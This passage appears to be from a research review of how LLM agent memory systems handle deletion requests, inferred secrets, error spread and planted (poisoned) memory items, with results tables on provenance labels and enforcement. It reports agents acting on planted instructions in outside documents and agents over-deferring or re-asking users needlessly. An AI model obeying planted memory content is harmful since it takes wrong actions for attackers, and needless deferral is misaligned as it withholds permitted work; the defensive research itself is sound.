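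Many systems had no way to act on a request to remove information. One stored the request as another message, and another wrote its notes once and never edited them. LangMem could delete information, but with GPT-5.6 Luna it also deleted facts the request hadn't mentioned, such as the user's street address. The model that kept the full conversation often refused to answer questions about unrelated facts. Systems were much better at replacing an old value with a new one, and every system succeeded at least 62% of the time on the two stronger models, but they usually revealed the old value when pressed.

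### Secrets that no single record states

Suppose a user asks an assistant to forget that their company hired a firm owned by the finance chief's wife. Even if the assistant deletes the one message that states this directly, it can still infer the fact from a contract that names the firm, a filing that names its owner, notes from a dinner that name the owner's husband, and a staff list that gives his job.

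Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *MEMCUT*, wrote 456 secrets of this kind into 15 fictional conversations averaging 2,893 turns. Each secret has about eight supporting messages, which imply it in about 16 different minimal combinations. If D is the set of messages that state the secret, a deletion X removes it only when

D ⊆ X, and X ∩ S ≠ ∅ for every combination S that implies it

So deletion has to break every combination, but it doesn't have to remove every supporting message. Three well-chosen deletions are enough on average, and five are always enough.

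The researchers measured recovery in two ways. In the first, the assistant answers a multiple-choice question using its own search. In the second, the same model receives all the surviving records that derive from the secret's messages. These are the ranges across four models for a store that keeps every message word for word:

| What was deleted | Recovered through the assistant's search | Recovered from the surviving evidence |
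|---|---|---|
| The direct statement and everything derived from it | 57–60% | 96–99% |
| That, plus the ten closest search results | 19–23% | 59–62% |
| That, plus ten messages a model picked from the twenty closest | 8–11% | 41–46% |

Across the five stores, the last method left 39% to 76% of secrets recoverable, so an assistant that can no longer answer a question may still have the answer in its store.

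The main obstacle was finding the evidence. A search for the user's request found only about half of it, because a contract or a dinner note doesn't resemble a request about a secret. Deleting all twenty candidates helped little, but letting the model pick its ten from sixty candidates instead of twenty cut recovery by 12 to 24 points.

The second measure is demanding because an intruder would have to find the relevant messages among thousands. The researchers also designed every secret to have a trail, so the study doesn't show how often real secrets have one.

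### Tying each record to its sources

Ameur and colleagues' system, Linera, deals with derived records by encrypting each one under a key that depends on its sources:

key of an original message = F(S, t)

key of a derived record = H(keys of its parents, F(S, t))

Here t is the record's tag, S is the system's master secret, and F and H are functions whose outputs nobody can predict without the inputs. To forget a message, the system changes S so that it no longer works for that message's tag but still works for all others. This removes the keys to the message and everything derived from it, including copies in old backups, without the system having to find those copies.

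The method requires knowing each record's parents. The safe rule counts everything the model could see when it wrote the record as a parent, whether or not the model used it. In the largest test, a model with 7 billion parameters wrote memories for ten long conversations containing 71 planted secrets. An attacker with every file and the current keys recovered 70 secrets after ordinary deletion, 67 when each record had its own independent key, and none under the safe rule. Under a looser rule, which counted only the three most similar items as parents, the attacker learned the topics of 13 secrets.

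The price is that innocent records disappear too. Suppose the system forgets each original message independently with probability p, and a derived record goes back to f of them. The record survives only if all f messages do. Each survives with probability 1 − p, so the record survives with probability

(1 − p)ᶠ

If users ask to forget 1% of messages, a record with 4 sources has a 96% chance of surviving (0.99⁴), and one with 100 sources has a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰). In a run with a smaller model, the writer read a whole session plus three earlier memories each time, and each record drew on 167 messages on average. For 167 sources, the formula gives a survival rate of 19% (0.99¹⁶⁷), or a loss of 81% of derived records. The actual loss was 74.8%, partly because the number of sources varied and records with few sources survive much more often than the average one.

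Writing from less text at a time avoids most of this loss. These are the results for the larger model after forgetting 1% of messages. The answer scores, out of 100, cover only questions whose evidence survived:

| What the writer reads at a time | Derived records lost | Score before forgetting | Score after forgetting | Score after rewriting lost records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A session and earlier memories | 73.0% | 27.8 | 13.8 | 27.9 |
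| Four turns | 3.8% | 31.8 | 30.7 | 31.8 |

A designer who expects deletion requests should therefore prefer short windows, at least with small models like these. Linera doesn't cover the model's weights, copies that left the system earlier, or other messages containing the same information, such as MemCut's trails. The condition in the first row of the MemCut table removes everything derived from the direct statement, but nearly every secret is still recoverable.

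*MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) takes a simpler approach, tracking the same links without encryption. It withdraws every record derived from a deleted or corrected source, then restores only those it can rebuild and check. Six existing systems left 70% to 94% of affected records in use. Withdrawal reduces this to zero by definition if the list of links is complete, so the more informative result is how many records the method could rebuild. After deletions, it restored 22% of the repairable records on one benchmark and 5% on another.

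### How a wrong record spreads

Some records should be removed because they are false. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) describes the basic loop, in which the agent retrieves a bad record, the record distorts its work, and the agent stores the result as a new record. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) adds that a faulty general rule can lead to experiences from which the agent infers the same rule again. Deleting the first record then leaves the records derived from it.

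Rewriting can also make a weak claim look strong. Kwon (2026), in *Manufactured Confidence*, gave two commercial memory products conversations that mentioned in passing that Alice was an administrator. Both products stored this as a plain fact. When Alice lost that role in a session the agent never saw, the agent wrongly approved 11 of 16 requests with one product and 12 of 16 with the other. No attacker was involved. When the correction came in the same conversation, the agent approved none.

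Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Become Memories*, traced a single wrong answer through the next 12 turns of a conversation. With one of two small models, the error raised the share of replies containing the false claim by 58 points on the next turn and by only 4 points on the twelfth. Direct questions could still elicit the claim after it had disappeared from ordinary replies. Correcting the conversation alone removed 27.5% of the remaining effect, correcting the memory removed 70.2%, and correcting both removed 98.3%. The error faded in a store that the model kept rewriting but persisted in one that kept separate entries, so rewriting can gradually remove an error as well as entrench it.

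Agents are poor at finding distorted records in their own memory. In *MemDoctor* (2026), 80% of distorted records were still in memory at the end of the dialogue, and 97% of the resulting wrong answers cited the distorted record. Without feedback, the model found nothing wrong in two-thirds of these cases. With feedback, it mostly attributed the error to the answering step, because the cited record appeared to support the answer.

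### Labels, checks, expiry and rollback

*The Price of Safety* (2026) sorts safeguards by when they act: before the agent writes a record, when it retrieves one, or just before it acts on one. Reviewing content before writing can miss false facts because they can look just like true ones. In *Utility Under Attack* (2026), a filter that caught 83% of hidden instructions rejected none of 360 planted memories. Ranking records at retrieval by the trustworthiness of their source had no usable setting.

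Provenance, a record of where each memory came from, works better as a limit on what the agent may do. Motwani (2026), in *Ask, Forget, Repair*, tested this with six models acting as office assistants over 60 simulated sessions. Each model faced 150 planted items in outside documents. The first three columns of results show how often an item later caused a wrong action. The last two show how often the assistant completed a request correctly without involving the user when there was no attacker:

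| Model | No safeguard | Labels shown to the model | Labels enforced by software | Unaided success, no safeguard | Unaided success, enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 93% | 67% | 5% | 100% | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 43% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 86% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 41% | 1% | 0% | 95% | 86% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 28% | 15% | 0% | 98% | 86% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 23% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 86% |
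| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2% | 1% | 0% | 89% | 86% |

Under enforcement, the assistant can't use an outside fact to make a payment or send data until the user confirms the fact. The assistant needed 15 such facts in 105 requests, and confirming each took one exchange with the user, which accounts for the 14%. The remaining 5% for Llama came from bad requests that the simulated user approved.

Labels without enforcement also led careful models to repeat questions, because the software marked the result as untrusted when it merged a user's own statement with an outside claim. Of Gemini's 155 exchanges with the user, 80 were about something the user had already supplied.

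The same experiment tested expiry and rollback. Outside facts expired after 20 sessions unless the user confirmed them, which limits how long a bad record can stay in memory but also removes good ones. To test rollback, Motwani withdrew every document that had carried a planted item. Without labels, 67% to 93% of the saved items remained, because the agent's notes didn't record their source. With labels, none remained. Motwani didn't measure how many good records the rollback removed.

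These results are encouraging but come from an easy test. The planted items were simple and didn't adapt to the safeguard, and the simulated user always knew the right answer when asked. Kwon found labels much less reliable. An "unverified" tag often failed, and agents told to distrust their memory referred every decision to someone else, even when the memory was correct. But all three models tested made the right decisions when they could check a second source, a reliable staff directory.

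### Never storing it in the first place

Because deletion is unreliable, an agent could decline to store some information. According to *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026), the simplest first line of defense is to set precise rules about what an agent may store. Information that is never stored leaves no derived records to track down, but the agent also can't use it later when it would have been useful.

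Suppose storing a detail gives the user 1 unit of benefit, there is a 2% chance that the user later wants it deleted, and a leak after that would do 100 units of harm. If deletion fails 40% of the time and every failure leads to a leak, the expected harm is 0.02 × 0.4 × 100 = 0.8, which is less than the benefit, so the agent should store the detail. If deletion fails 76% of the time, the expected harm is 1.52, so the agent should not store it. An agent can therefore safely store more when deletion is more reliable.

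Among Motwani's models, Claude Haiku 5.5 saved something from only 6 of 108 planted documents, which explains its low error rate without any safeguard. But it saved only three of eight legitimate payment accounts, and GPT-6 Luna saved none. With no attacker and no safeguard, 4% to 5% of these two models' requests failed because the necessary detail was missing.

A company's own test of a filter shows a similar loss of useful content. In *FSFM*, Gu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) report that their system for China Mobile's assistant removed all hazardous content and kept "more than 70%" of high-value content, so it may have lost nearly 30% of what it was supposed to keep.

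Retention policies are a middle course in which the agent stores information but discards it on a schedule or when space runs out. *Forgetful but Faithful* (Alqithami, 2025) gives each record a sensitivity score and compares six such policies in 300 simulated runs. A hybrid of several rules did best, scoring about 0.91 on a measure that combines privacy with coherence, task completion, social recall and cost. Because the measure combines all five, it is hard to tell from the score whether discarded information was really gone.

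Refusing to store a secret also doesn't help when ordinary records imply it. Never storing the direct statement would leave at least as much evidence as deleting it and everything derived from it, and in MemCut 85% to 99% of secrets were still recoverable after that deletion. A rule that judged each message separately would reject the sentence about the finance chief's wife but store the contract, the filing, the dinner notes and the staff list.
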